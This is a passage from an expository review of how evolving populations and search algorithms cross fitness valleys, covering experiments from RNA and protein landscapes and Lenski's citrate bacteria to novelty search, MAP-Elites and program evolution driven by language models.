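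Robustness therefore hinders adaptation when each genotype already borders on every phenotype, or when *q* is past its best value. The waiting time is also closer to what the simple view predicts in a larger population or at a higher mutation rate, presumably because such populations are diverse even without much robustness. Draghi and colleagues estimated that an RNA molecule of 40 nucleotides borders on about 19 structures out of more than 60,000, and that a neutral mutation replaces about 30 per cent of them. Simulated RNA populations adapted fastest at intermediate robustness, as the model predicted.

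Some evidence comes from living organisms. *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (2008) reports that robust virus strains evolved heat tolerance more readily than fragile ones. But Draghi and colleagues point out that comparing high with low robustness can't reveal a peak at intermediate levels, so experiments need to cover a range of values.

Draghi, Parsons and Plotkin (2011), in *Epistasis Increases the Rate of Conditionally Neutral Substitution in an Adapting Population*, found that mutations whose neutrality depends on the rest of the genotype take over an adapting population more often than the classic rate for neutral mutations predicts. A neutral change on a successful line of descent is therefore more likely than a random neutral change to have contributed to a later improvement.

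### Routes on measured landscapes

Measurements are needed to tell whether real landscapes offer ways around their valleys. An early test, *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues, 2006), examined TEM-1, an enzyme that protects bacteria against penicillin-like antibiotics. Five mutations together raise resistance to a newer drug, cefotaxime, about 100,000-fold. The experimenters built all 32 combinations of these mutations and measured the resistance of each. Of the 120 orders in which the five mutations could occur, only 18 raised resistance at every step, and several of those were very improbable. Four of the five mutations did not raise resistance when combined with some sets of the others.

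Sign epistasis blocked 85 per cent of the direct routes but left the resistant enzyme reachable. This figure comes from a very small landscape, with two variants at each of five sites, which leaves out any other mutation that might have opened another route. Draghi and Plotkin also warn that mutations that spread together may interact differently from those that did not, so a landscape built only from successful mutations can misrepresent the surrounding landscape.

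In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (2016), Wu, Dai and colleagues measured a landscape where each variant has far more neighbours. They varied four sites in GB1, part of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies, and allowed all 20 amino acids at each site, making 160,000 variants in all. Fitness meant how well a variant folded and bound its target in a test tube. Only 2.4 per cent were fitter than the natural protein. The best was nearly nine times as fit, according to *How far can you go?* (2026), and differed from the natural protein at all four sites.

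Wu and colleagues first looked at small pieces of this landscape in the same way as the TEM-1 experiment. They found 29 cases in which four mutations led to the only peak among the 16 combinations. Between 1 and 12 of the 24 direct routes were open in each case. They then allowed two kinds of indirect step:

- In a *conversion*, a site changes to a third amino acid, which is in neither the starting nor the final variant, and later changes again to the final one.
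- In a *detour*, a different site changes for a while and later changes back.

When reciprocal sign epistasis between two mutations blocked the direct routes to combining them, at least one conversion provided a route of rising fitness around the block in more than 40 per cent of cases. Detours did so in less than 20 per cent of cases, but a detour could use only two other sites in the experiment. The whole protein has 56 amino acids, so many more detours could exist.

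The landscape had 30 peaks, 15 of them higher than the natural protein. With direct routes only, 34 per cent of all variants could reach all 15 of these higher peaks through beneficial steps alone. When indirect routes were also allowed, 93 per cent could. A search that always took the most beneficial step available reached one of the 15 from 99 per cent of starting points.

A few features of the experiment limit what we can infer from these percentages. Wu and colleagues chose four sites that interact unusually strongly, which should make routes harder to find. They also counted any amino acid change as a single step, which makes routes easier to find, since one change in the DNA can produce only about 6 of the 19 alternatives. When they allowed only those changes, fewer variants were reachable, but indirect routes still helped substantially. They estimated the fitness of the 6.6 per cent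 of variants that they could not measure well. Finally, a population will not necessarily take a route that exists. Conversions made up 59 per cent of steps when all beneficial mutations were equally likely to spread, but only 17 per cent when the most beneficial one always spread.

The largest of the three landscapes is that of *folA*, an *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) edited nine of the gene's nucleotides in living bacteria and measured the fitness of more than 260,000 of the 262,144 possible genotypes in the presence of the drug. Because they changed nucleotides rather than amino acids, a single mutation can produce each step. They searched a part of the landscape containing 135,178 genotypes and found 514 peaks, which is about as rugged as Wright feared.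 Yet many routes that rise in fitness at every step lead to the highest peaks.

The sets of starting genotypes that can lead to each peak overlap heavily. Papkou and colleagues conclude that ruggedness need not prevent adaptation but can make its outcome depend on chance. A population on this landscape has a fair prospect of becoming highly resistant, but it is hard to predict from its starting genotype which resistant genotype it will reach.

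All three landscapes concern improving a single protein that already works. They don't show that rising routes lead to capabilities that need several genes or new parts. In Covert's copy-loop case, where the landscape contained such a capability, 20 populations failed to find one.

### Hidden variation in sexual populations

Sex makes valleys harder to cross in one respect. An individual with all the mutations for a higher peak will almost certainly mate with one that lacks them, and recombination then breaks up the combination. Selection removes the separated mutations. The combination can spread only if its mutations are already common enough for recombination to assemble it more often than break it up.

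*Cryptic Genetic Variation Can Make Irreducible Complexity a Common Mode of Adaptation* (Trotter, Weissman and colleagues, 2013) suggests that mutations can become common while their effects are hidden. *Cryptic variation* consists of genetic differences that have little or no effect under normal conditions. Biologists call something that masks these differences an *evolutionary capacitor*, and stress can expose them by disabling it. A standard example is Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold and so masks some of their defects until heat overburdens it.

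In the simulations, selection at first acts only weakly against the hidden mutations, so drift makes some of them fairly common. The environment then changes so that each mutation is clearly harmful by itself but a full set is beneficial. The population eventually either loses one of the mutations or fixes them all. The chance of fixing any given set falls as the set grows, because more mutations have to be common at the same time.

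The number of possible sets of variants rises at the same time. A population with 100 hidden variants contains 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million sets of four. Trotter and colleagues estimate around 100 million sets of four for a population the size of the fruit fly's. In the model, when mutations were numerous and well hidden, the growing number of sets outweighed the falling chance of each, and more than half of the adaptations needed two or more mutations. The depth of the fitness valley made surprisingly little difference.

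This calculation assumes that a random set of four mutations is about as likely to be useful as a single random mutation. Nobody knows whether this is true. Trotter and colleagues accept that their conclusion would fail if each added mutation reduced the chance by many orders of magnitude. That might happen for a capability whose parts must fit together closely. The model shows that sexual populations have many chances to cross wide valleys, but it does not show how many peaks are on the other side.

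Hayden and colleagues (2011) found that populations of an RNA enzyme that had accumulated cryptic (hidden) variation adapted faster to a new target molecule, through a genotype with several changes. Those populations were asexual, so the benefit does not depend on recombination. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* describes as highly contested the idea that organisms evolved mechanisms for masking variation because of such benefits.

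### Peaks that become slopes

A population stuck on a fitness peak may be able to leave when a change in the environment removes the peak. In the four-genotype landscape with valleys on both routes, the mutation from a to A is a step towards AB but lowers fitness by 5 per cent. If the food supply changes for a few hundred generations and makes A beneficial, selection moves the population to Ab. When the old food returns, Ab is again less fit than ab, so the population is now at the bottom of the valley. Its fitness would rise by about 5 per cent if it returned to ab and by about 16 per cent if it went on to AB. Either may happen, depending on which mutation comes first and whether any ab individuals have survived.

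Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019) studied such changes in Avida in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*. They ran 50 populations in each of three environments, all starting from an organism that could perform both XOR and EQU. XOR always earned a reward. EQU earned a constant 32-fold reward in the first environment. In the second, mild environment, the EQU reward came and went about every 15 generations. In the third, harsh environment, it alternated with a 32-fold penalty.

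Over about 6,000 generations, new lineages took over the whole population an average of 18 times in the constant environment, 21 times in the mild one and 88 times in the harsh one. Organisms from the harsh environment gained and lost EQU quickly as conditions changed. They carried many disused remnants of earlier EQU code, which a few mutations could restore.

The experimenters then added rewards of about 20 per cent for each of a large set of new functions, and now the populations from the mild environment adapted better than those from the harsh one. Repeated takeovers had left the populations from the harsh environment with little diversity, and their stored code was useful mainly for the function they had repeatedly gained and lost. So a changing environment can prepare a population better for changes like those it has already met than for new ones.

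### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

The best-known replay experiments in living organisms use *E. coli*. Lenski founded 12 populations from one ancestor in 1988, and they have been transferred to fresh medium every day since, with samples frozen at regular intervals. The medium contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and much more citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. No population used the citrate for more than 30,000 generations, but one was doing so by generation 31,500, and its numbers later rose several-fold.

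In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) considered two explanations for the trait. It might require one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have made it easier to evolve. To test these explanations, they revived bacteria from different generations and ran three sets of replays. If the first explanation were right, bacteria from early and late samples should evolve the trait equally often.

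| Set of replays | Populations | Populations that evolved citrate use |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 4 |
| Second | 340 | 5 |
| Third | 2,800 | 8 |

All 17 successful replays started from bacteria sampled at generation 20,000 or later. Blount and colleagues also found no cells that could use citrate among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. They concluded that at least one *potentiating* mutation, which made the trait more likely without producing it, had arisen by generation 20,000. Even among replays started from these later samples, only a small fraction succeeded.

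Sequencing showed how the trait arose. *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is silent when oxygen is present. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, found that a stretch of DNA containing *citT* had been duplicated, which put one copy under the control of a switch that works in oxygen. The old protein gained a new use because the cell now made it when oxygen was present. At first this allowed only very weak growth on citrate.

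Quandt, Deatherage and colleagues (2014) then removed mutations from an evolved citrate user to find which ones the trait needed. More than 70 had accumulated by the time the trait appeared, but full use of citrate needed only the change to *citT* and a later mutation that increased production of a second transport protein, DctA. The potentiating mutations were no longer needed, so removing them from the finished bacterium would not have revealed their role. Similarly, testing the finished organism in one of Covert's replays would not have revealed the harmful mutation that had since vanished.

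Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation in the Lenski evolution experiment*, traced one of these mutations to *gltA*, the gene for an enzyme in the cell's central metabolism. The mutation was beneficial when it arose, rather than neutral or harmful, because it helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a waste product they release while consuming glucose. It later helped keep the first, weak citrate users from dying out. Once citrate use had improved, the same mutation became harmful, and further mutations in *gltA* reduced the enzyme's activity to below its original level. This is the only potentiating mutation that we understand well. Others probably existed, and their effects when they arose are less clear.

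### Was the trait ever rare?

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) argued that the long wait was an artefact of Lenski's conditions. They took *E. coli* strains from outside his experiment and kept them in media where citrate was the main or only food. They obtained 46 independent citrate users, some within as few as 12 generations, with the same kinds of changes to *citT* and *dctA* as in Lenski's bacteria. Improved versions appeared within 100 generations. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016) added that Lenski's bacteria spend part of each day growing on glucose, so selection for citrate use acts on them only intermittently.

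Lenski accepted the results but not the interpretation. His group had claimed that the trait depended on history *in the long-term experiment*, and he seems to be right that results from a different environment can't refute that. The replays had compared early and late bacteria under the same conditions and found a difference. But the 46 mutants do show that the earlier mutations weren't strictly necessary for an *E. coli* cell to evolve citrate use when selection for it was stronger and steadier.

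Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) helped to explain the delay by putting the first *citT* change into bacteria from many points in the population's history. The change was already slightly beneficial in the original ancestor, so it did not require a harmful step at the start. But other mutations that improved growth on glucose helped much more, and bacteria carrying them would have outcompeted any early citrate user. Some of those mutations then made the *citT* change harmful. A weak citrate user had a reasonable chance of surviving long enough to become a strong one only after further mutations had restored the change's benefit and large improvements had started to run out.

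## Search algorithms that keep low-scoring but different solutions

Competition could eliminate Lenski's early citrate users before their new ability helped them much, but the designer of a search algorithm can protect such variants by changing the rule for which candidates to keep. Simulated annealing randomly accepts some candidates that score worse. Since 2008, computer scientists have developed algorithms that keep a candidate because it behaves differently from the others, even when its score is low.

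### A maze with a misleading score

An objective is *deceptive* when improving its score leads the search away from the solution the designer wants. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a Chinese finger trap. To escape, the wearer first has to push their fingers together, which seems to make matters worse because the apparent way out is to pull them apart.

Their test problem was to get a simulated robot through a two-dimensional maze to a goal. A neural network, a set of connected units that turns sensor readings into movements, steered the robot. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest walls and four gave the rough direction of the goal. The score depended only on how close the robot was to the goal when its time ran out. Both mazes had dead ends that led close to the goal. In the harder one, the search had to pass through robots that finished much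 farther from the goal before it could find one that reached it.

Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with NEAT, an algorithm that starts from small networks and adds units and connections by mutation. They varied only the rule for choosing parents. They ran each rule 40 times on each maze, testing up to 250,000 robots per run.

| Parents chosen by | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average robots tested | Hard maze: runs solved | Hard maze: average robots tested when solved |
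|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 | not given |
| Novelty of behaviour | 40 | 18,274 | 39 | 35,109 |
| Chance | 21 | not given | 4 | not given |

On the hard maze, choosing parents by score worked no better than choosing them at random. (A later passage in the paper gives four successes for the score instead of three, which doesn't change this result.) On the medium maze, choosing by score did help, but it needed three times as many robots as choosing by novelty.

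These results could mean that objectives in general guide search poorly, or only that this one did. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, reran the experiment with a third kind of score, which gave a robot credit for each invisible waypoint it passed along the correct path. Search by closeness to the goal again solved the hard maze in only 4 of 30 runs. Search with waypoints needed 26,954 robots on average to find a solution, compared with 33,320 for novelty search. So an objective works well here if it rewards the right intermediate steps. Novelty search did about as well without any information about the path, which is its main advantage because in most hard problems nobody knows where to put the waypoints.

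### Novelty search step by step

Novelty search replaces the score with a measure of how unusual a candidate's behaviour is. It repeats the following steps:

1. Test the candidate and record a *behaviour description*, a short list of numbers. In the maze, this was the robot's final position.
2. Find the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them.
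3. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, add the candidate to the archive.
4. Choose the most novel candidates as parents and mutate them.
5. Check whether any candidate has reached the goal, and stop if one has.

The novelty of a candidate *x* is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μ*ₖ*)]

where μ₁ to μ*ₖ* are its nearest neighbours. Suppose that earlier robots finished 10, 12, 13 and 40 metres along a corridor, and that *k* is 2. A robot that finishes at 11 metres is 1 metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1. One that finishes at 30 metres is 10 metres from one neighbour and 17 from another, so its novelty is 13.5. The second robot is the more likely parent, wherever the goal may be. (In the maze, Lehman and Stanley squared the distances, and Woolley and Stanley used 15 neighbours.)

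The archive prevents the search from repeatedly returning to the same regions. If the algorithm compared candidates only with the current population, a region would look new again as soon as the population left it. A long archive slows the comparisons, but Lehman and Stanley found that keeping only the latest 250 entries did no harm on the hard maze, where all 40 runs succeeded.

Novelty search avoids trying everything because a huge number of networks send the robot to the same place, and the search rewards that place only while it is new. NEAT also starts with simple networks, so the search exhausts the simple behaviours first. Once the search has found several ways of hitting the first wall, a robot can only do something new by getting past that wall.

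### Which differences count as new

The experimenter's choice of behaviour description can reintroduce knowledge of the problem. Final position is a natural description for a task whose solution is a position, so Lehman and Stanley tried several other descriptions on the hard maze.

They first made the description much longer, recording the robot's position 200 times during its run. This gave 400 numbers per robot and a vast space of possible behaviours, but novelty search solved the maze about as quickly as before. They then made the description coarser by laying a grid over the maze and treating robots that finished in the same square as identical. Of 960 runs on 24 grids, all but four solved the maze within 500,000 tests. On the worst grid, which had only 16 squares, the search took about three times as long as with the original description.

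When Lehman and Stanley tried a third description, each robot's score alone, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. This description treats all robots at the same distance from the goal as the same, so it can fail to distinguish a robot that has started along the right path from one in a dead end. A coarse description does little harm when it groups robots that finish near each other, but one that groups a stepping stone with a dead end can cause the search to lose the stepping stone.

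A larger behaviour space hurt novelty search when the extra behaviours were easy to produce and useless. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls so that robots could wander into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always finish somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. Search by score solved it in 2 of 100. The 400-number description had not caused this problem, probably because the walls still limited what a simple network could do.

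### A grid of local champions

Novelty search ignores how well a candidate performs. *Quality-diversity* algorithms look for solutions that are both good and different. The best known is MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), which Mouret and Clune describe in full in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015).

In MAP-Elites, the user chooses a score and a few features of interest, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into intervals to form a grid of cells. The algorithm fills some cells with random solutions. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of its occupant, and measures the offspring's score and features, which determine the offspring's cell. If that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score, the algorithm places the offspring there. Otherwise it discards the offspring. Each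 cell therefore keeps only the highest-scoring solution found for it, called its *elite* or champion, and champions of different cells do not compete with each other.

The following invented example has three cells, for low, medium and tall robots. The score is the distance in metres that a robot walks.

| Round | Parent | Offspring | Low champion | Medium champion | Tall champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
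| Start | | | 5 | empty | empty |
| 1 | Low, 5 | Medium, 3 | 5 | 3 | empty |
| 2 | Medium, 3 | Tall, 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Tall, 1 | Tall, 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Tall, 4 | Medium, 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | Medium, 7 | Low, 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

MAP-Elites kept the first three offspring even though none walked as far as 5 metres. An algorithm that kept only the best robot would have discarded them. The tall robot that walked only 1 metre became an ancestor of the best medium robot, and then of a low robot that beat the original champion of its cell. The lineage crossed a fitness valley without a special rule for accepting lower scores, because each step was an improvement in the cell where it landed.

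Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel image. The grid separated the networks by the total cost of their connections and by how modular they were. In 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and found better solutions in them. Its best network overall also performed better, even though the ordinary algorithm selected only for performance. Most champions had parents from nearby cells. But when Mouret and Clune traced the full ancestry of four randomly chosen champions, the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid. They called these data preliminary, and four lineages are too few to establish how often such detours were necessary.

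### How often champions change cells

A *goal switch* happens when the offspring of one cell's champion takes over another cell. *AI-GAs* (2019) compares it to a species that evolves in one niche and then invades another. Goal switches let a line of solutions that developed elsewhere replace one that is stuck in its cell, and a useful invention can spread through many cells.

The Innovation Engine is a version of MAP-Elites in which each cell has its own task. Several researchers have counted its goal switches, in which a cell's new champion has a parent from another cell. In the original system, each cell's task was to produce images that a trained neural network would recognise as a particular class of object. The University of Oslo's *ICCC'24 update* reports that 17.9 per cent of new champions in this system came from a different class. In a version that generated sounds, each class had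 an average of 34.3 new champions, of which 21.7 (63.2 per cent) came from another class. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) reports that the rate was higher still in variants that updated their description of the sounds during the search, with nearly all new champions having parents in other cells.

These percentages are easy to overinterpret because they also depend on how closely offspring resemble their parents. MAP-Elites picks parents at random from the whole grid, so if an offspring's cell were unrelated to its parent's, about 99.9 per cent of new champions in a grid of 1,000 equally good cells would have parents from other cells. A rate near 100 per cent may show mainly that offspring resembled their parents too little to compete for the same cell, while a rate of 17.9 per cent shows that most resembled them enough to do so.

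The rules for taking over cells also affect how much of the map a search fills. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026), a new sound could normally take every cell in which it beat the occupant, and the whole map was full from the first sound onwards. When each sound could take only one cell, the search filled about 57 per cent of the map, but a combined measure of quality and diversity rose in much the same way.

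Preventing goal switching, in which offspring move to a different cell from their parent's, is more informative than counting how often it happens. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) describes a version of MAP-Elites in which each cell stands for a different set of objectives. When the experimenters kept offspring in their parent's cell, champions were replaced less often and the final grid held more distinct solutions. Fewer replacements don't necessarily mean worse champions. A 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, summarised by Mouret and Clune, is better evidence about champion quality. MAP-Elites found higher-scoring solutions for each cell than separate searches that each worked on one cell. Champions from other cells therefore helped as a group, though the comparison doesn't show that any particular one was necessary.

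The voting experiment also shows how hard it is to predict which champion will be useful elsewhere. With five objectives per cell, any two cells shared an average of 1.87 objectives. When an offspring displaced a champion, its parent's cell and the champion's cell shared an average of up to 1.92. The difference was statistically significant but very small, so similarity between tasks would have been a weak guide to where the next champion would come from.

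### Images that nobody set out to make

On the website Picbreeder, people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images, chose the ones they liked, and received a new set of mutated offspring. Visitors could publish an image they were satisfied with, and others could continue breeding from it. A small neural network drew each image by calculating the appearance of every point from its position. The site had no overall target, and the images often changed character over the generations. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* shows an alien face whose descendants came to look like a racing car.

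Woolley and Stanley had earlier tried to re-evolve some of the published images on purpose. They used the same evolutionary algorithm but replaced the visitors' choices with a score for similarity to the target image. Visitors had reached a picture of a skull in 74 generations. Twenty automated attempts, each 30,000 generations long, failed to reproduce it. The algorithm also failed to reproduce the other more interesting images, including a butterfly.

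Stanley argued in slides for a Santa Fe Institute workshop that a better measure of similarity would have made the search worse. The ancestors of the skull did not look like skulls, so a search using a more accurate measure would have rejected them more reliably. Users had kept those ancestors because they found them interesting for other reasons.

Twenty failures can't rule out an occasional success, but a larger weakness of the comparison is that the researchers chose the skull afterwards, from a large collection, because it was striking. Nobody using Picbreeder had asked for a skull, so the 74 generations measure how quickly users reached something striking, not how quickly they could have reached a skull. If users started again, they would probably end up with different images. The experiment is good evidence that similarity to the skull is a deceptive objective, but not that a search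 without a target would find a skull for somebody who needed one.

Woolley and Stanley's 2013 experiment is a fairer test of human judgement because everyone had the same goal. Six people familiar with evolutionary algorithms guided the evolution of maze robots. At each turn they chose promising robots, then ran either a single round of breeding, a short novelty search or an ordinary search by score. They solved the hard maze in all 30 runs, using an average of 7,481 robots and only 32 human choices.

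People can see the way through the maze, which could explain their advantage. Woolley and Stanley reply that the search with waypoints also had the correct path built in and still needed 26,954 robots. They think people noticed other things, such as a robot that got further down the right corridor but made needless loops that would be hard to correct later. This is plausible, though the waypoints did not give the search everything a person can see. Woolley and Stanley accept that only experiments in other domains can show how general the advantage is.

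### The same picture from two kinds of search

The path a search takes may also affect the internal structure of the solution it finds. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) compared networks from Picbreeder with networks they trained to draw the same images. They trained these networks with gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's connection strengths, or *weights*, to reduce its error. Because each network draws a single picture, the output of every unit inside it can also be displayed as a picture, which shows how the network builds up the image.

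The finished pictures were practically the same, but the networks produced them very differently. In the Picbreeder network, units tended to represent meaningful parts of the image, and some changes to a single weight altered the picture in a sensible way, such as opening or closing the mouth. In the trained network, the parts of the skull were scattered over many units, and similar changes distorted the whole image. Kumar and colleagues call this disorder *fractured entangled representation*. They suggest it could make large AI models worse at generalising, creative work and learning new things.

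If this is right, two systems with equal scores can differ greatly in evolvability, and a system's history would matter even after its intermediates were gone. But the two methods differed in several ways, any of which could explain the result. The Picbreeder networks grew from small ones, people chose the parents, and the search had no target, while gradient descent adjusted a network of fixed shape to match a given image. The examples are also just a handful of pictures from very small networks, and Kumar and colleagues offer the extension to large models as a hypothesis.

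### Keeping the right intermediates

Combining novelty and performance in one search can go wrong in a less obvious way. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, give an example with four solutions whose behaviour is a single number:

| Solution | Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 11 |
| C | 11 | 10 |
| D | 21 | 0 |

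The algorithm has to delete one of them. Three common ways of combining novelty with score all delete C, which behaves almost like B and scores lower. The remaining solutions still span the full range from 0 to 21. If D instead had a behaviour of 22, C and D would be slightly more novel, and A would rank lowest even though A itself had not changed. All three methods would then delete A, the only solution at its end of the range, and the span would shrink to 12.

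Meyerson and Miikkulainen wanted a rule under which this could not happen. They let solution *x* *dominate* solution *y* if

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*) − *d*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0

where *f* is the score and *d* is the distance between the two behaviours. A solution that scores 10 dominates one that scores 4 if their behaviours are 3 apart, because 10 − 4 − 3 is positive. If they are 8 apart, the weaker one is safe. A solution can therefore have a low score and survive, provided that it is different enough from every better one. Moving another solution farther away can never cause it to become dominated. MAP-Elites turns out to be a special case in which the distance is zero within a cell and infinite between cells.

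They built an algorithm on this rule, with a weight *w* that sets how much distance counts relative to score, and a second version that adjusts *w* during the run. They first tested whether each algorithm could find all four peaks in a landscape and keep a solution near each. Novelty search found the peaks fastest but did not reliably keep solutions near them. Both new algorithms did, as did an older method in which solutions compete on score only with those that behave similarly. MAP-Elites explored slowly. When its cells were small, it seldom picked a parent at the edge of the explored area, and when they were large, it seldom produced an offspring that reached the next cell.

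Keeping intermediates is useful only if the search can build on them, so the next landscape required solutions to be combined. Each solution consisted of two numbers. From a starting point with a score of 1, three ridges led to tips with scores of 2, 2 and 3. The tip that scored 3 was a dead end, but taking one number from each of the two solutions that scored 2 produced a solution that scored 4, where three new ridges began. To progress, an algorithm had to keep both solutions that scored 2 even after it had found the one that scored 3. In one version, one number counted 100 times as much as the other in the behaviour description, and in another version, 10,000 times as much.

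The last landscape had local peaks along a narrow region surrounded by random scores, in a behaviour space of 10, 20 or 30 dimensions. The table gives the average best score across ten runs.

| Algorithm | Combining task, ×100 | Combining task, ×10,000 | Narrow region, 10 dimensions | Narrow region, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 2.55 | 2.55 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Novelty only | 6.49 | 9.36 | 2.85 | 2.68 |
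| Competition among similar solutions | 6.02 | 6.13 | 2.82 | 2.71 |
| Behaviour domination, fixed *w* | 22.41 | 9.57 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| Behaviour domination, adjusted *w* | 11.76 | 15.68 | 3.01 | 2.71 |

On the combining task, search by score averaged less than 3 points, the score at the first dead end. Behaviour domination did much better, but with a fixed *w* it lost more than half its advantage when the behaviour description changed scale. On the narrow region, every method that used behaviour did worse as the number of dimensions grew. At 30 dimensions, novelty search did slightly worse than plain search by score, and even the best version of behaviour domination did not do significantly better than plain search.

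Like the designers of Avida, Meyerson and Miikkulainen built the stepping stones into their landscapes. Their results show which algorithms can use stepping stones where they exist, but not how common these are in practical problems.

### Cost, and when plain optimisation is enough

MAP-Elites searches the whole grid, so it needs many evaluations. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells, but ten features give 10 billion. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) explains that the features must be detailed enough to preserve potential stepping stones without making the number of cells unmanageable. One remedy is to divide the space into a fixed number of irregular regions, regardless of how many features it has.

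Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, observed that the best solutions in different cells often have similar genotypes. They designed a mutation rule that uses these similarities to reach comparable results with fewer evaluations. Reducing the number of evaluations matters most when each one is slow, as it is when the archive holds coding agents instead of simulated robots.

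A large archive also can't compensate for a genotype that can produce few new solutions. In the 2026 sound experiments, one set of runs evolved only networks that generate patterns. Almost all the champions at the end of these runs had appeared between iterations 150,000 and 250,000. When the sound-processing part of the system also evolved, new champions continued to appear throughout the second half of the run, and the final map contained more distinct sounds.

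Where the score is a good guide, keeping different solutions is wasted effort. Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search does not work for every problem, and Woolley and Stanley think that ordinary optimisation is probably the best way to perfect a behaviour once the search has found it. The people in their maze experiment roughly followed this pattern. On the hard maze, they chose novelty search 59 per cent of the time and optimisation 12 per cent. On the medium maze, where the score was less misleading, they chose optimisation nearly twice as often.

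## Coding agents and programs evolved with language models

Novelty search and MAP-Elites have rules for which candidates to keep, but in the experiments described so far, they changed those candidates at random. Researchers have since used *language models*, neural networks trained to predict text, to make the changes. A language model can rewrite several parts of a program in one edit, so it may cross in a single step a valley that random mutation would have to cross one step at a time.

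### Edits that change several parts at once

Most random changes to a program either do nothing or break it. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) instead mutated programs with a language model trained on changes that programmers had made to code files on GitHub. Each change came with a short message describing its purpose, and the model learned to predict the change from the file and the message. For each mutation, the researchers gave the model a program and a message asking, for example, for a small change to one function.

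They compared this with random mutation on a function that tells whether an odd number of its four inputs are 1. They put up to five bugs into a working version, first by misnaming its four variables one after another and then by changing a 2 to a 3. A mutation succeeded only if it repaired every bug at once. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of its 100,000 attempts repaired all five. The language model did repair all five. Its success rate hardly changed as more variables were misnamed, and dropped only with the fifth bug, which was of a different kind.

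Random mutation makes each correction independently, so if each of five corrections had a 1 in 100 chance, all five would occur together once in 10 billion attempts. But a language model that corrects one misnamed variable will probably correct the others too. If it had a 1 in 100 chance of making the first correction, and then made the other four half the time, all five would occur together once in 200 attempts. The width of a valley therefore depends partly on what counts as a single change.

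This test probably overstates the language model's ability, because the repaired code was the kind that people normally write. In the main experiment, the programs described two-dimensional walking robots for a simulator called Sodarace, which the model had not been trained on. Starting from one mediocre hand-written robot, the model and MAP-Elites together produced hundreds of thousands of working programs. Lehman and colleagues argue that neither the model nor evolution with ordinary mutation could have come close to this alone.

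Large edits also make a line of descent harder to interpret. A typical mutation in Avida changed one instruction. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that gained 9,663 lines of code in eight rounds of editing, or about 1,200 lines per round. An edit that large can contain both a harmful change and the change that makes it useful, so fitness never drops. It can also contain passengers, which are changes kept only because they arrived with a useful one, and undoing the whole edit would not separate them from the changes that mattered.

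### Does program search need a diverse population?

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to evolve programs and has improved several mathematical bounds. Its code is not public, so other researchers have built similar open systems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) explains that these systems show a language model some earlier programs, chosen for a mixture of high scores and diversity, and ask it for an improved version. A common test problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii have the largest possible sum.

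Many of these systems divide the population into *islands* that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs, like the local groups in Wright's theory. *CreativeBench* (2026) used an open system called OpenEvolve with a population of 1,000 programs, five islands and an exchange every 50 generations.

Several teams have tested parts of their systems by changing them or switching them off. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that always modifying the best program so far gave quick gains that soon levelled off. Favouring better programs without excluding the rest gave steadier progress and a better final result, while ignoring scores worked worst. Rejecting near-copies of existing programs also helped considerably. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), searches could beat AlphaEvolve's result when they showed the language model two or three other programs as inspiration, but not when they showed it none.

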